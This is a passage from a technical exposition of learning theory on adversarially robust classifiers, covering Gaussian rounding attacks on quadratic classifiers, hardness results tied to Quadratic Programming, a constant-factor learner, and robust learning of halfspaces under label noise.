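including when i = j. Also, E[ẑ_i] = u_i·u_0. Substituting both into g gives E[g(ẑ)] = V. On average, then, the rounded point does at least as well as the best point in the cube.

The price is that ẑ may lie outside the cube. By Pythagoras, μ_i² + σ_i² = ‖u_i‖² ≤ r², so each coordinate has a mean of size at most r and a standard deviation of at most r. A standard Gaussian exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). Adding this up over n coordinates gives

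Pr[ some |ẑ_i| > (1 + t)r ] ≤ 2n·e^(−t²/2).

The right-hand side becomes small once t is a suitable multiple of √log n. This factor appears in the radius because the largest of n Gaussians tends to be about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from its mean.

In the example with three coordinates, all the means are zero and the rounded coordinates always sum to zero. One possible draw, (1.2, −1.2, 0), gives q = 1.44, so g = q − 1.2 is positive and the attack has found an adversarial example of size 1.2. The nearest adversarial example has size √1.2, about 1.10.

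Fixing the vector u_0 keeps the linear term intact, because the variable ẑ_0, which stands for the number 1, is then always exactly 1. If we rounded the vector for this variable like the rest, ẑ_0 would be a random number, sometimes negative, that multiplies every linear term.

### From the average to a single draw

A random quantity can have average V and still rarely reach V. For example, a quantity that equals a million with probability one in a million, and zero otherwise, has average 1 but almost never reaches 1. If g(ẑ) behaved like this, the attack might need a million draws, and the few successful draws might be the ones with enormous coordinates.

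Awasthi and colleagues rule this out with hypercontractivity, a property of low-degree polynomials in Gaussian variables that bounds their higher moments in terms of their second moment. Since g(ẑ) is a quadratic polynomial in ζ, it equals or exceeds its average with probability at least a constant that doesn't depend on n or g.

For quadratics, a short calculation gives an explicit constant. Let Y = g(ẑ) − V, which has mean zero, and suppose Y is not constant. After a rotation of ζ, Y is a sum of independent terms of the form λ(ζ² − 1) + βζ, and computing their moments shows that E[Y⁴] ≤ 15·E[Y²]². Hölder's inequality then keeps E|Y| from being too small:

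E|Y| ≥ E[Y²]^(3/2) / E[Y⁴]^(1/2).

Because Y has mean zero, its positive part accounts for half of E|Y|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that half is at most E[Y²]·Pr[Y > 0]. Together these give

Pr[Y > 0] ≥ E[Y²]² / (4·E[Y⁴]) ≥ 1/60.

If a draw violates the size bound with probability below 1/60, it has a constant probability of having both a high enough value and small enough coordinates. The attack discards draws whose coordinates are too large and keeps the one with the highest value among the rest. To fail with probability at most η, it needs a number of draws proportional to log(1/η).

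This proves Theorem 4.3 of Awasthi and colleagues. For some constant C, quadratic classifiers have a polynomial-time attack with γ = C√log n that fails with probability at most η. Using this attack in the ellipsoid loop gives their Corollary 5.5, that quadratic classifiers are O(√log n)-approximately robustly learnable. If the learner's constraints require a margin of 1, that margin absorbs the solver's small additive error.

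A learner could also skip the random draws and use rounding only in the proof. The conditions on a certificate (t, λ_1, …, λ_n) are linear in t, the λ_i and the classifier's coefficients, so the learner can require a certificate at r/γ for every training point and solve for the classifier and all the certificates in one semidefinite program. A classifier that is robust at r satisfies these constraints, because if V were positive at r/γ for some training point, rounding would produce an adversarial example within r, and none exists. But the program needs a 785 × 785 matrix constraint for every training image, so it suits only small samples.

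### The factor for an image of 784 pixels

Suppose the size bound may fail in 1% of draws. Setting 2n·e^(−t²/2) = 0.01 with n = 784 gives

t = √(2 ln 156,800) ≈ 4.89,

so γ = 1 + t ≈ 5.89. If some quadratic classifier is perfect at r = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the learner's guarantee holds at 0.3/5.89 ≈ 0.051.

Each draw then succeeds on both counts with probability at least 1/60 − 1/100 = 1/150, so about 690 draws reduce the failure probability of one attack to 1%. The attack solves the semidefinite program only once, and the draws take little computation by comparison.

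The factor 1 + t is slightly larger than necessary because it allows the mean and standard deviation of a coordinate to both equal r, which μ_i² + σ_i² ≤ r² rules out. Under that constraint, |μ_i| + tσ_i is at most r√(1 + t²), which lowers the factor for 784 pixels to 4.99. The table gives both factors at the same 1% failure rate, and its last row is for a color image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Coordinates n | 1 + t | Guaranteed radius if r = 0.3 | √(1 + t²) | Guaranteed radius if r = 0.3 |
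|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.90 | 0.061 | 4.03 | 0.075 |
| 784 | 5.89 | 0.051 | 4.99 | 0.060 |
| 150,528 | 6.87 | 0.044 | 5.95 | 0.050 |

The dimension matters little in this range, and most of the loss already occurs at n = 10. But even a factor of 5 is a large loss for images. Two images differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so if both labels occur, the tested radius must stay below 0.5. The guaranteed radius for 784 pixels must therefore stay below about 0.085, or 0.10 with the sharper factor, no matter how well separated the data are.

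### The link to Quadratic Programming

The rounding comes from work on a problem called Quadratic Programming, which is to maximize q(x) = Σ a_ij x_i x_j over x in {−1, 1}^n, where every a_ii is zero. Charikar and Wirth (2004), in *Maximizing quadratic programs*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an x for which q(x) is within a factor of O(log n) of the maximum.

Restricting x to the corners of the cube does not change the maximum. For any point y in the cube, set each x_i independently to +1 with probability (1 + y_i)/2 and to −1 otherwise. The average of x_i x_j is then y_i y_j for i ≠ j, so the average value of the objective at these random corners is at least its value at y.

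Charikar and Wirth solve the same kind of relaxation, without u_0, and project the vectors onto a random Gaussian direction. Since they must return a point in the original cube, they divide every projection by T = √(4 ln n), truncate the few that still exceed 1 in absolute value, and round the result to a corner. Dividing the coordinates by T divides the value of q by T². Awasthi and colleagues skip the division, which keeps the full value of q but makes the coordinates larger by a factor of order T.

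This exchange works for any homogeneous quadratic q, because q(sz) = s²q(z). Suppose an attack returns a point in the cube of half-width γr whose value is at least the maximum over the cube of half-width r. Dividing the point by γ puts it in the smaller cube, with at least 1/γ² of that maximum. Conversely, if a point in the smaller cube has at least 1/κ of the maximum, multiplying it by √κ gives at least the full maximum. A radius factor of γ therefore corresponds to a value factor of γ². For n = 784, the analysis of the older algorithm guarantees about 1/37 of the maximum, which corresponds to a radius factor of √37 ≈ 6.1, close to the 5.89 computed above.

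The rule works in both directions, so an attack with a much smaller γ would also improve on the O(log n) approximation factor for Quadratic Programming. Arora, Berger and colleagues proved in *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs* that this problem is hard to approximate within some power of log n.

The loss can be smaller for special matrices. Each matrix defines a graph that joins i and j whenever a_ij is nonzero. *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2020) cites a result of Alon and others that the same relaxation achieves a constant factor if the graph can be colored with a bounded number of colors so that neighbors always differ. If each pixel interacts only with the four pixels next to it, two colors suffice, as on a checkerboard. The scaling rule then gives a constant γ for attacks on such forms, but it does not directly give a learner, because re-centering adds linear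 terms.

The scaling rule fails for polynomials with linear terms. For example, 2z − z² has its maximum over [−1, 1] at z = 1, where it equals 1. Stretching that point to z = 2 gives 0, and stretching it to z = 3 gives −3. The rounding with u_0 avoids this problem because it never stretches a point it has already rounded. The linear term depends only on the means μ_i, which the rounding keeps at their values from the relaxation.

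### Degree three and above

The difficulty comes from interactions between coordinates; high degree alone does not reduce the radius. Consider classifiers of the form sgn(p_1(x_1) + … + p_n(x_n)), where each p_i is a polynomial of degree at most d in one coordinate. Sums and shifts of such functions have the same form, and an attacker can maximize each p_i over its interval separately, so this class has γ = 1 for every fixed d.

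For degree 2, Gaussian rounding handles these interactions because every matrix the relaxation can produce is the second-moment matrix of some Gaussian distribution. The standard relaxations for higher degrees, called sum-of-squares relaxations, also assign values to products of three or more coordinates. Those values satisfy many of the rules that real averages obey, but there may be no distribution that has them as its moments. Gaussian rounding cannot reproduce them in general, because the first two moments of a Gaussian already determine its third.

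Some other roundings for homogeneous polynomials have larger losses. *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) approximates the maximum of a homogeneous cubic within a factor of order √(n/k) in time 2^O(k) · poly(n). With k = log n, the time is polynomial and the factor is √(n/log n). Khot and Naor had already achieved this factor on the corners of the cube with a randomized search, but the newer method also certifies an upper bound on the maximum.

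*Hardness and Approximation Results for L_p-Ball Constrained Homogeneous Polynomial Optimization Problems* (Hou and So, 2012) obtains a value factor of order (n/log n)^(d/2−1) for homogeneous polynomials of degree d, in every ℓp ball with p from 2 to infinity. Stretching a point by s multiplies the value of such a polynomial by s^d, so for odd d the radius factor is the d-th root of the value factor, of order (n/log n)^(1/2−1/d). For cubics this is (n/log n)^(1/6), so even there the loss grows as a power of n.

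Better rounding of the same relaxations could not reduce the loss in radius to √log n. Hsieh and colleagues note that sum-of-squares relaxations of any constant degree overestimate the maximum of random cubics by a factor of roughly n^(1/4). A certificate based on these relaxations therefore loses a radius factor of at least roughly n^(1/12).

Even degrees are also harder because many of the algorithms maximize the absolute value of the polynomial. For odd degrees this is enough, since replacing z with −z flips the sign. For even degrees, the algorithm may return a point where g is very negative, but the adversary needs g to be positive. Hsieh and colleagues describe maximizing the polynomial itself in even degrees as an outstanding open question.

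These results cover only homogeneous polynomials, whereas re-centering leaves the learner with terms of different degrees. *Approximation Algorithms for Discrete Polynomial Optimization* (He, Li and Zhang, 2012) gives algorithms for such mixed polynomials in binary variables, and *Inhomogeneous polynomial optimization over a convex set* does so over convex sets such as the cube. But the second paper gives only a relative guarantee, that the value found is at least some fraction of the way from the minimum to the maximum. If g ranges from −1000 to 1, a point halfway up has value −499.5. This point is not an adversarial example, and finding it does not prove that none exists.

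Some mixed polynomials do have an ordinary guarantee. *Computing the partition function of a polynomial on the Boolean cube* (2015) cites an algorithm that comes within a factor of O(√N) of the maximum over the corners of the cube, for polynomials of fixed degree with N monomials and no constant term. But an attack must also overcome a constant term, so reaching 1/√N of the maximum of the other terms may not be enough. With mixed degrees, the adversary can't rely on scaling up the perturbation to make up the difference.

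Recent work on Euclidean spheres has not removed the obstacle. Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026), in *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere*, give a shorter proof of a 2017 bound of order (n/k)^(d/2−1) for degree-d polynomials, where k is the degree of the relaxation. In November 2026, *Hardness of Approximation for Polynomial Optimization over Sphere* still gave √(n/log n) as the certifiable polynomial-time factor for cubics. On a sphere of radius r, one can raise the degree of a low-degree term by multiplying it by ‖z‖²/r², which equals 1 there. This makes some mixed polynomials homogeneous, but the identity fails once the attack moves a point off the sphere, and the cube has no such identity.

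Hsieh and colleagues handled one mixed cubic by exploiting extra structure. In a 3SAT formula, each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. The gain over 7/8 is a cubic polynomial with lower-degree terms. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the lower-degree terms obey additional constraints, which the relaxation can include. The resulting algorithm satisfies about 7/8 + n^(−3/4) of the clauses, up to logarithmic factors. A similar method for robust learning would need constraints that hold for every candidate polynomial the ellipsoid loop might test, and those candidates can have any coefficients.

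## Hardness results for quadratic classifiers

The learner for quadratic classifiers loses a factor of order √log n because its attack subroutine, which must work on any quadratic, loses that factor. No efficient attack can limit this loss to a constant factor. Awasthi and colleagues argue that learners are similarly limited. Their argument holds for γ = 1 but fails for larger γ, because a learner can choose a classifier that is easier to check. A short calculation shows that such a choice reduces the loss to less than a factor of 3.4.

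### Attacks on a given classifier

By the scaling rule, no efficient attack has γ below √κ if Quadratic Programming is hard to approximate within a factor of κ.

In 2005, Arora and colleagues established this hardness for κ = log^c n with some constant c > 0, so attacks lose at least a factor of order log^(c/2) n. The result assumes that some NP problems can't be solved in quasi-polynomial time, 2^(polylog n), which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The assumption would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of that hypothesis and published a version formalized in the proof checker Lean, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The disproof's algorithm solves satisfiability problems in subexponential time, which may still be far slower than quasi-polynomial time. The disproof would therefore remove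 an argument for the assumption without refuting it.

In *SDP gaps and UGC-hardness for Max-Cut-Gain*, Khot and O'Donnell (2009) constructed quadratics for which the semidefinite relaxation exceeds the true maximum by a factor of order log n. An attack that relies on this relaxation therefore cannot reduce the loss in perturbation radius below a factor of order √log n, though another method might.

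Their other main result depends on the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a list of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that, for any small δ, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − δ of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a formal version in Lean, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*.

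Khot and O'Donnell study Max-Cut-Gain, the special case of Quadratic Programming in which no weight is positive. The task is to split a graph's vertices into two groups so that the fraction of edges between them exceeds ½, the average for a random split, by as much as possible. Assuming the conjecture, they show that when the best split reaches ½ + ε, it is NP-hard to find one that reaches ½ + Cε/log(1/ε), for some constant C. The ratio between the two gains is log(1/ε)/C, which exceeds any constant once ε is small enough. As of 2009, NP-hardness without the conjecture had been proved only up to a ratio of 13/11.

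With the conjecture proved, approximating Quadratic Programming within any constant factor is NP-hard, so by the scaling rule no polynomial-time attack on quadratic classifiers has a constant γ unless P = NP. This consequence follows directly, though neither Khot and O'Donnell nor Awasthi and colleagues draw it. The same holds for randomized attacks unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve with one-sided error. This assumption is weaker than the one Arora and colleagues need, but the conclusion is also weaker, because the conjecture covers each fixed ε and sets no rate at which ε may shrink as n grows. It therefore gives no hardness factor that is a power of log n.

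### A test point for one classifier

These results limit algorithms that must check a given classifier. A learner can return a different classifier if the first is hard to check. If the data consist of a single point, for example, a constant classifier is robust there at every radius. With more points, a different quadratic may fit the data and be easy to certify.

Awasthi and colleagues try to remove this freedom with a set of labeled points that force any acceptable quadratic to stay close to an intended one. The points have n + 1 coordinates (x, z), where z is a height. Given the matrix A of a Quadratic Programming instance, the intended classifier is sgn(xᵀAx − z), which outputs +1 below the surface z = xᵀAx and −1 above it.

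Suppose the maximum of xᵀAx over the corners {−1, 1}^n is either below s or above κs, and it is hard to tell which. Awasthi and colleagues set the perturbation radius to r = 1/s and place a test point with label −1 at (0, 2r).

If the maximum is below 100, the surface is lower than 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 everywhere that a perturbation of size 0.01 can move the point. A perturbation of this size can lower z only to 0.01, so the point stays above the surface and the classifier is robust there.

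Now let κ = 100 and suppose the maximum is above 10,000. Because xᵀAx grows with the square of the perturbation, a perturbation of size 0.001 can lift the surface above 0.01, and a value gap of 100 becomes a radius gap of 10. The exact factor here is a little smaller, because an adversary with a smaller radius also lowers z by less. The classifier is certain to fail only when the perturbation size is at least about 0.0014, or r/7.3. The factor comes close to 10 when r is larger relative to 1/s and the test point is raised to match.

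### Points that tie down the other coefficients

To constrain the learner's choice, Awasthi and colleagues add points that limit every coefficient of a competing quadratic q. They first scale q so that the coefficient of z is −1. They can do this because q must label (0, 1) as −1 and (0, −1) as +1, which is impossible if z has coefficient zero. Let A′ be the matrix of q's quadratic part in x. Dutta explains what each group of points is for:

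| Nonzero coordinates of x | Heights | Terms of q that they limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±1, ±2r and ± a very large number | The constant and z² |
| One, at ±τ for a large τ | ±4nτ | x_i² and z·x_i |
| Two, at distances where the intended xᵀAx is about ±1 | ±2 | Linear terms, and the size of a′_ij from above |
| The same two, at twice the distance | 1 | The sign of a′_ij, and its size from below |

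In the first three groups, points at positive heights have label −1 and points at negative heights have label +1. In the last group, the label depends on the sign of the intended xᵀAx. Altogether there are 6n² − 2n + 6 points, or 59,806 for n = 100.

The last two groups contain most of the points. Suppose a_ij is positive and x_i and x_j have the same sign. At the shorter distance, the intended surface has height about 1, and the label −1 at height 2 forces a′_ij to be less than about 2a_ij. Doubling both coordinates quadruples the surface's height, and the label +1 at height 1 forces a′_ij to be more than about a_ij/4. So each entry of A′ is within a constant factor of the corresponding entry of A.

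The final step turns the points into a learning problem. The distribution is uniform over N such points, and the learner must achieve robust error at most 1/(2N). Each point has probability 1/N, so the learner must be robustly correct on all of them.

Theorem 6.3 of Awasthi and colleagues states that, assuming NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish point sets on which some quadratic classifier is robust at radius r from those on which none is robust even at r/γ, for γ up to a constant times √κ. Theorem 6.1 was intended to state the same result, but a misprint in the second radius multiplies r by up to √κ instead of dividing it. Dutta repeats the misprint.

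The condition NP ≠ RP is enough only if the value gap κ is NP-hard. For the gap of log^c n from Arora and colleagues, the theorem would also need their assumption about quasi-polynomial algorithms, extended to randomized algorithms because the learner may be randomized. The theorem would then give a lower bound of order log^(c/2) n for learners, while the algorithm achieves √log n. These bounds would match up to constants only if Quadratic Programming is hard to approximate within a factor of order log n.

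### Two errors in the proof

The proof assumes that if the entries of A and A′ agree within constant factors, so do the maxima of the two quadratics. This fails when large terms cancel. Let n = 100 and let every off-diagonal entry of A′ be −1. Then xᵀA′x = 100 − (x_1 + … + x_100)² at every corner, with a maximum of 100. Let A be the same matrix, except that the entries linking the first 50 coordinates to the last 50 are −2. Then xᵀAx reaches its maximum of 5,100 when the first 50 coordinates are +1 and the rest are −1. The maximum is 51 times larger, although no entry has changed by more than a factor of 2.

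Placing the points farther from the origin would fix this step. At distance t, the intended surface has a height of order t², while perturbations of size r change that height by order t. Pairs of points just above and below the surface can therefore leave room for those perturbations and still determine a′_ij to within an error of order 1/t.

The other error concerns the point (0, −2r) with label +1. For the intended classifier to be robust there, the surface must not drop below the point, so the proof needs a bound on the minimum of xᵀAx, but it uses only the bound on the maximum. With n = 100 and all off-diagonal entries equal to −1, the maximum is 100 and the minimum is −9,900. Take s = 101, so r ≈ 0.0099. If the adversary raises every coordinate of x by r, the surface drops to about −0.97, far below the point's height of −0.02. The intended classifier is therefore not robust, although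 the maximum is below s. Rescaling A does not help, because the height of the surface and the height of the point shrink together.

Lowering the point to about −0.98 makes the intended classifier robust there, but it also lets the learner subtract a constant from xᵀAx − z, which moves the surface down. The test point at height 2r is then far above the surface, so the classifier can be robust there even if the maximum of xᵀAx is large.

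If the largest positive and negative values of xᵀAx are similar in magnitude, Grothendieck's inequality shows that the semidefinite relaxation estimates them within a constant factor. So when κ is large, an instance can be hard only if the largest negative value is much larger in magnitude than the largest positive value.

### A learner with a constant loss

The same shift leads to a better learner, which neither Awasthi and colleagues nor Dutta considers. Suppose a quadratic f\*(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + c is robust at r on the training examples. Let H be the maximum of uᵀAu over the cube where every coordinate of u is at most 1 in absolute value, and let −L be the minimum over the same cube.

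Take a positive example x_i and a perturbation y of size at most r/γ. Add a further step u of size at most (1 − 1/γ)r. Both y + u and y − u have size at most r, so f\* is nonnegative at both perturbed points. Since f\* is quadratic,

f\*(x_i + y + u) + f\*(x_i + y − u) = 2f\*(x_i + y) + 2uᵀAu.

The left side is nonnegative, so f\*(x_i + y) ≥ −uᵀAu. Choosing u to make uᵀAu as negative as possible gives

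f\*(x_i + y) ≥ (1 − 1/γ)² r² L.

For negative examples, the same argument shows that f\* is at most −(1 − 1/γ)² r² H. Robustness at r therefore forces a margin at the smaller radius r/γ. Adding a suitable constant to f\* divides the margin evenly, so that the shifted classifier has margin at least

½(1 − 1/γ)² r² (H + L)

on every example, under every perturbation of size at most r/γ.

A semidefinite certificate succeeds if this margin exceeds the error of the relaxation. To bound the error, write

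xᵀAy = ((x + y)/2)ᵀA((x + y)/2) − ((x − y)/2)ᵀA((x − y)/2).

For any two corners x and y, the right side is at most H + L. On the cube of half-width 1, Grothendieck's inequality therefore bounds the relaxed value of the quadratic part by K(H + L), where Khot and O'Donnell give K ≈ 1.78 as the best known upper bound. At radius r/γ, this bound is multiplied by (r/γ)². A real adversary can achieve the full effect of the linear part while losing at most (r/γ)²(H + L) in the quadratic part. The relaxation therefore overestimates the adversary's effect by at most (1 + K)(r/γ)²(H + L).

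The margin is larger than this error if (γ − 1)² > 2(1 + K), that is, if γ is above about 3.36. Then, whenever some quadratic is robust at r, there is a solution to the semidefinite program that searches for a classifier and a certificate for every training point. Its output is robust at r/γ on the training examples, and the earlier sample-size arguments extend this to new points. If the tested radius is 0.3, the guaranteed radius is about 0.089 for any number of pixels, compared with 0.051 or 0.060 from Gaussian rounding at 784 pixels.

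This is consistent with the hardness of attacks. An attack must work on every quadratic, including those whose surface passes very close to a data point, while the program can choose a classifier with enough margin for the relaxation to certify it.

The program also shows that Theorem 6.3 cannot be repaired for large κ. If the program finds no solution at radius r/3.4, no quadratic classifier is robust at radius r. A correct reduction with a large enough radius gap would therefore let the program solve the hard instances of Quadratic Programming in polynomial time. Theorem 6.3 and the Unique Games result would together have ruled out every constant γ for learners that must return a quadratic, so the theorem is false for large κ unless NP = RP.

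### Keeping the full radius

At γ = 1 the forced margin is zero, and a separate construction by Awasthi and colleagues shows hardness. It places pairs of points so precisely that only one quadratic surface can classify them robustly. The label is +1 above the surface z = xᵀAx and −1 below it.

The construction starts each pair from a random point on the surface, far from the origin. It shifts every coordinate by r to get a point above the surface, and by r in the opposite direction to get a point below it. The signs of the surface's slope determine the directions in x. The two points are 2r apart in every coordinate, so the cubes of half-width r around them touch only at the starting point. A quadratic that is robust on both points must change sign at the starting point, so it is zero there.

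Each such zero gives one linear equation in the coefficients of the quadratic. With more than (n + 1)² random pairs, the only solutions are multiples of z − xᵀAx. This fixes the surface, so a single test point above the origin shows whether the maximum of xᵀAx is below the chosen threshold.

The touching point cannot have both labels, so the construction needs perturbations strictly smaller than r. The definition of robust error also allows perturbations of size exactly r, which the published proof does not cover.

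Theorem 6.7 extends this to learners that may make many mistakes. The data now contain n³ copies of the test point and n³ pairs, or 3n³ points in total. A quadratic with robust error ε fails on 3εn³ points. If ε is below 1/3, it cannot fail on every copy of the test point, and for large n it must be robust on more than (n + 1)² complete pairs. Those pairs determine its surface, and the test needs only one copy of the test point on which the quadratic is robust.

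The theorem states that, assuming NP ≠ RP, for every ε below 1/4 no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish distributions on which some quadratic has zero robust error at r from those on which every quadratic has robust error above ε. The appendix states a limit of 2/7 for finite point sets, although the counting argument works up to 1/3. The argument cannot exceed 1/3 with these points, because a classifier that always outputs +1 fails only on the lower member of each pair and so has robust error 1/3.

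Exact Quadratic Programming is NP-hard, so this result does not depend on the gap from Arora and colleagues or the Unique Games Conjecture. Given this result and the constant-factor learner, it is still open which values of γ between 1 and 3.36 an efficient learner can achieve.

### Which learners the hardness covers

Hardness proofs in ordinary learning theory often run a hypothetical learner on a difficult data set and check the classifier it returns against the examples. In robust learning, that check can itself be NP-hard, so Awasthi and colleagues state their result for algorithms that always either return a robust classifier or declare failure.

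The γ-approximate definition is weaker, since it requires nothing when no quadratic is robust at r. A learner can easily satisfy it on the data sets behind Theorem 6.7 by matching up the pairs, calculating their midpoints and solving linear equations for the surface. The resulting classifier is robust whenever any quadratic is, even though the learner cannot tell whether a robust quadratic exists. The proof therefore shows that learning with a reliable report of failure is hard at γ = 1, but it does not show that the weaker definition is hard to satisfy. Proving that would require data on which a robust classifier is hard to find as well as hard to verify.

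| Task | Achieved γ | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack any given quadratic | Order √log n | Every constant, unless NP = RP |
| Return a robust quadratic or report failure | About 3.36 | 1, unless NP = RP |

The second row covers only proper learners. An improper learner can give each new point the label of the nearest training point in the ℓ∞ norm. In the data sets behind Theorem 6.7, points with opposite labels are at least 2r apart with high probability, so this rule is correct under every perturbation smaller than r. The rule works whether or not a robust quadratic exists, so its success does not help solve the Quadratic Programming instance.

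NP-hardness proofs rarely apply to improper learners, because a reduction usually produces only polynomially many examples, which a learner can memorize. A hardness proof for improper learners needs data spread over too many points to list, with labels that no efficient program can predict on new points. Constructing such data requires a problem that is hard on typical instances, whereas NP-hardness only concerns the worst case.

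Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008) made this obstacle precise for ordinary PAC learning in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*. They proved that a large class of reductions, including the standard kind that maps each instance of one problem to an instance of another, cannot show that improper learning is hard assuming only P ≠ NP, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes above NP that most theorists believe are distinct. Hardness results for improper learners therefore usually start from cryptographic assumptions.

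## Linear classifiers, with and without label noise

For a halfspace, a single formula gives the worst perturbation, and with clean labels an efficient learner keeps the full radius. With label noise, the loss of radius can return, this time because the labels no longer show reliably which training examples a good classifier should get right.

### Perturbations beyond ℓp balls

Montasser and colleagues prove the clean-label result for many kinds of adversary. Let U(x) be the set of points to which the adversary can move x. Their learner needs a separation oracle for U(x), which takes a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from U(x). To check whether a halfspace is robust on an example x, the learner uses the ellipsoid method to look for a point in U(x) that lies on the wrong side of the halfspace's boundary. If it finds one, it uses that point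 to rule out the halfspace. Otherwise, the halfspace is robust on x.

U(x) doesn't have to be convex. A halfspace that labels two points correctly also labels the segment between them correctly, so robustness on U(x) is the same as robustness on its convex hull. If the adversary may rotate an image by any whole number of degrees up to 10 in either direction, the learner only has to check 21 rotated copies of each image.

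The theorem also covers halfspaces in transformed inputs. A quadratic classifier is a halfspace in the space of monomials of degree at most 2, so it could be learned at the full radius if the convex hull of the transformed cube had an efficient separation oracle. With such an oracle, the ellipsoid method could efficiently maximize any quadratic over the cube, which is NP-hard, so no such oracle exists unless P = NP.

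The requirement is close to necessary, because Montasser and colleagues prove a converse. An efficient procedure that decides whether any given halfspace makes a mistake somewhere in a convex set U(x) yields an approximate separation oracle for U(x).

### Labels flipped at random

The mildest kind of noise is random classification noise. Some halfspace is robust at radius r on the true labels, and each label is then flipped independently with probability β < ½. The flips are unpredictable, so the best achievable error is β, and the goal is an error of β + ε.

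Theorem 4.1 of Montasser and colleagues states that halfspaces are efficiently learnable at the full radius under this noise, for all ℓp perturbations. Their proof only establishes this for radius r/2, which gives γ = 2. They remark that the same method works for radius (1 − c)r for any constant c > 0.

Their learner minimizes a convex loss. Let s = y(w·x), with w scaled so that a perturbation of size r can lower s by at most r. The loss is

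(1 − θ)(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r, and θ(1 − s/r) if s > r,

where θ is slightly above β. For β = ε = r = 0.1, it is about 0.104.

Take a point whose score would be above r with its true label. With probability 1 − β the label is intact, and the loss favors a higher score with strength θ. With probability β the label is flipped, and the loss favors a lower score with strength 1 − θ. On average these nearly cancel, leaving θ − β. If the score with the true label is instead some z between −r and r, they don't cancel, and the point adds an average penalty of

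(1 − β)(1 − 2θ)(1 − z/r).

This penalty explains the loss of radius. It is large at z = r/2, so a classifier with a small total penalty can't have many points below r/2. But at z = 0.99r the penalty is 50 times smaller, so many such points can add little to the total. To guarantee 0.99r, the learner has to minimize the loss about 50 times more precisely, which takes about 2,500 times as many examples.

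A second stage, which is not in the paper, recovers the full radius. The learner first finds a halfspace with plain error very close to β. Under random flips, a classifier's plain error equals β plus (1 − 2β) times the fraction of points on which it disagrees with the true labels, so this halfspace agrees with the true labels on almost all points. The learner then draws m fresh examples, replaces their noisy labels with the halfspace's predictions, and runs the clean-label algorithm on them at radius r.

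If the first halfspace disagrees with the true labels on at most a fraction 0.05/m of points, all m new labels are correct with probability at least 95%. When they are all correct, the relabeled sample is robustly separable at r. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the earlier formula gives m ≈ 79,000, so the first halfspace can be wrong on at most about one point in 1.6 million. Reaching that accuracy takes a very large but still polynomial number of examples. A polynomial-time learner can therefore handle random flips without losing any radius, if its running time may also depend on the number of bits in the data, as it does with clean labels.

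### Robust error as margin error

In the agnostic setting, any label may be wrong, and the wrong labels may follow a pattern. The work on this setting uses an older idea, the margin.

Consider halfspaces of the form sgn(w·x) and ℓp perturbations, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size r changes w·x by at most r‖w‖_q, and some perturbation achieves this. So, apart from ties at the boundary,

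err_r(w) = Pr[ y(w·x)/‖w‖_q ≤ r ].

The margin of an example (x, y) is y(w·x)/‖w‖_q, its signed distance from the hyperplane in the ℓp norm. If w = (3, 4) and a positive example has w·x = 2, the margin is 2/5 = 0.4 under ℓ2 perturbations and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 under ℓ∞ perturbations.

A halfspace is therefore robust at radius r on exactly the examples it classifies with margin above r. Losing radius means accepting a smaller margin than the competitor's. Large-margin classification goes back to the perceptron of 1958, and Diakonikolas and colleagues use this equivalence to turn algorithms for it into robust learners.

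They scale the data to fit in the unit ball of the ℓp norm, so the perturbation radius r lies between 0 and 1. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, subtracting ½ and doubling the result makes them fit in the unit ℓ∞ ball. A perturbation of 0.03 per pixel then becomes r = 0.06.

### Why both the radius and the error have to give

The agnostic guarantee introduced earlier is

err_{(1−ν)r}(w) ≤ α · OPT_r + ε,

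where OPT_r is the smallest robust error of any halfspace at r. Exact competition means ν = 0 and α = 1. Relaxing only one of the two still leaves proper learners with an intractable problem.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for ℓ∞ perturbations with r = ½, no polynomial-time proper learner that keeps the full radius (ν = 0) achieves any constant α, assuming NP is not contained in RP. They start from ordinary learning with noisy labels, where it is already NP-hard to come within a constant factor of the fewest possible mistakes. They append the label y to each example x as an extra coordinate, and they add many copies of the positive example (1, …, 1, 0).

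We scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1, and let v be the weight of the extra coordinate. The added copies have margin ½ only if the other weights sum to at least ½, which leaves at most ½ for v. An original example has margin y(w·x) + v, because y · y = 1. Since v is at most ½, this margin reaches ½ only if y(w·x) ≥ 0, which means w classifies the original example correctly. So robust learning at r = ½ is as hard as the original problem.

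If the radius shrinks at all, the same argument gives only y(w·x) ≥ −ν. The hard instances of the original problem have no margin to offset the ν, so the reduction fails.

The other option is to give up radius but keep α = 1. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) shows that this is still hard even if the learner gives up the whole radius and aims only for plain error close to OPT_r. Under a standard assumption of parameterized complexity, no proper learner achieves that error in time f(1/r) · poly(n, 1/ε) for any function f.

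The reduction starts from finding a k-clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. The halfspace has one weight per vertex, and the intended solution puts 1/√k on each vertex of the clique. Its margin is of order 1/√k, so 1/r depends only on k. A learner with the running time that the result rules out would find k-cliques in time g(k) times a polynomial in the size of the graph, which most theorists think is impossible.

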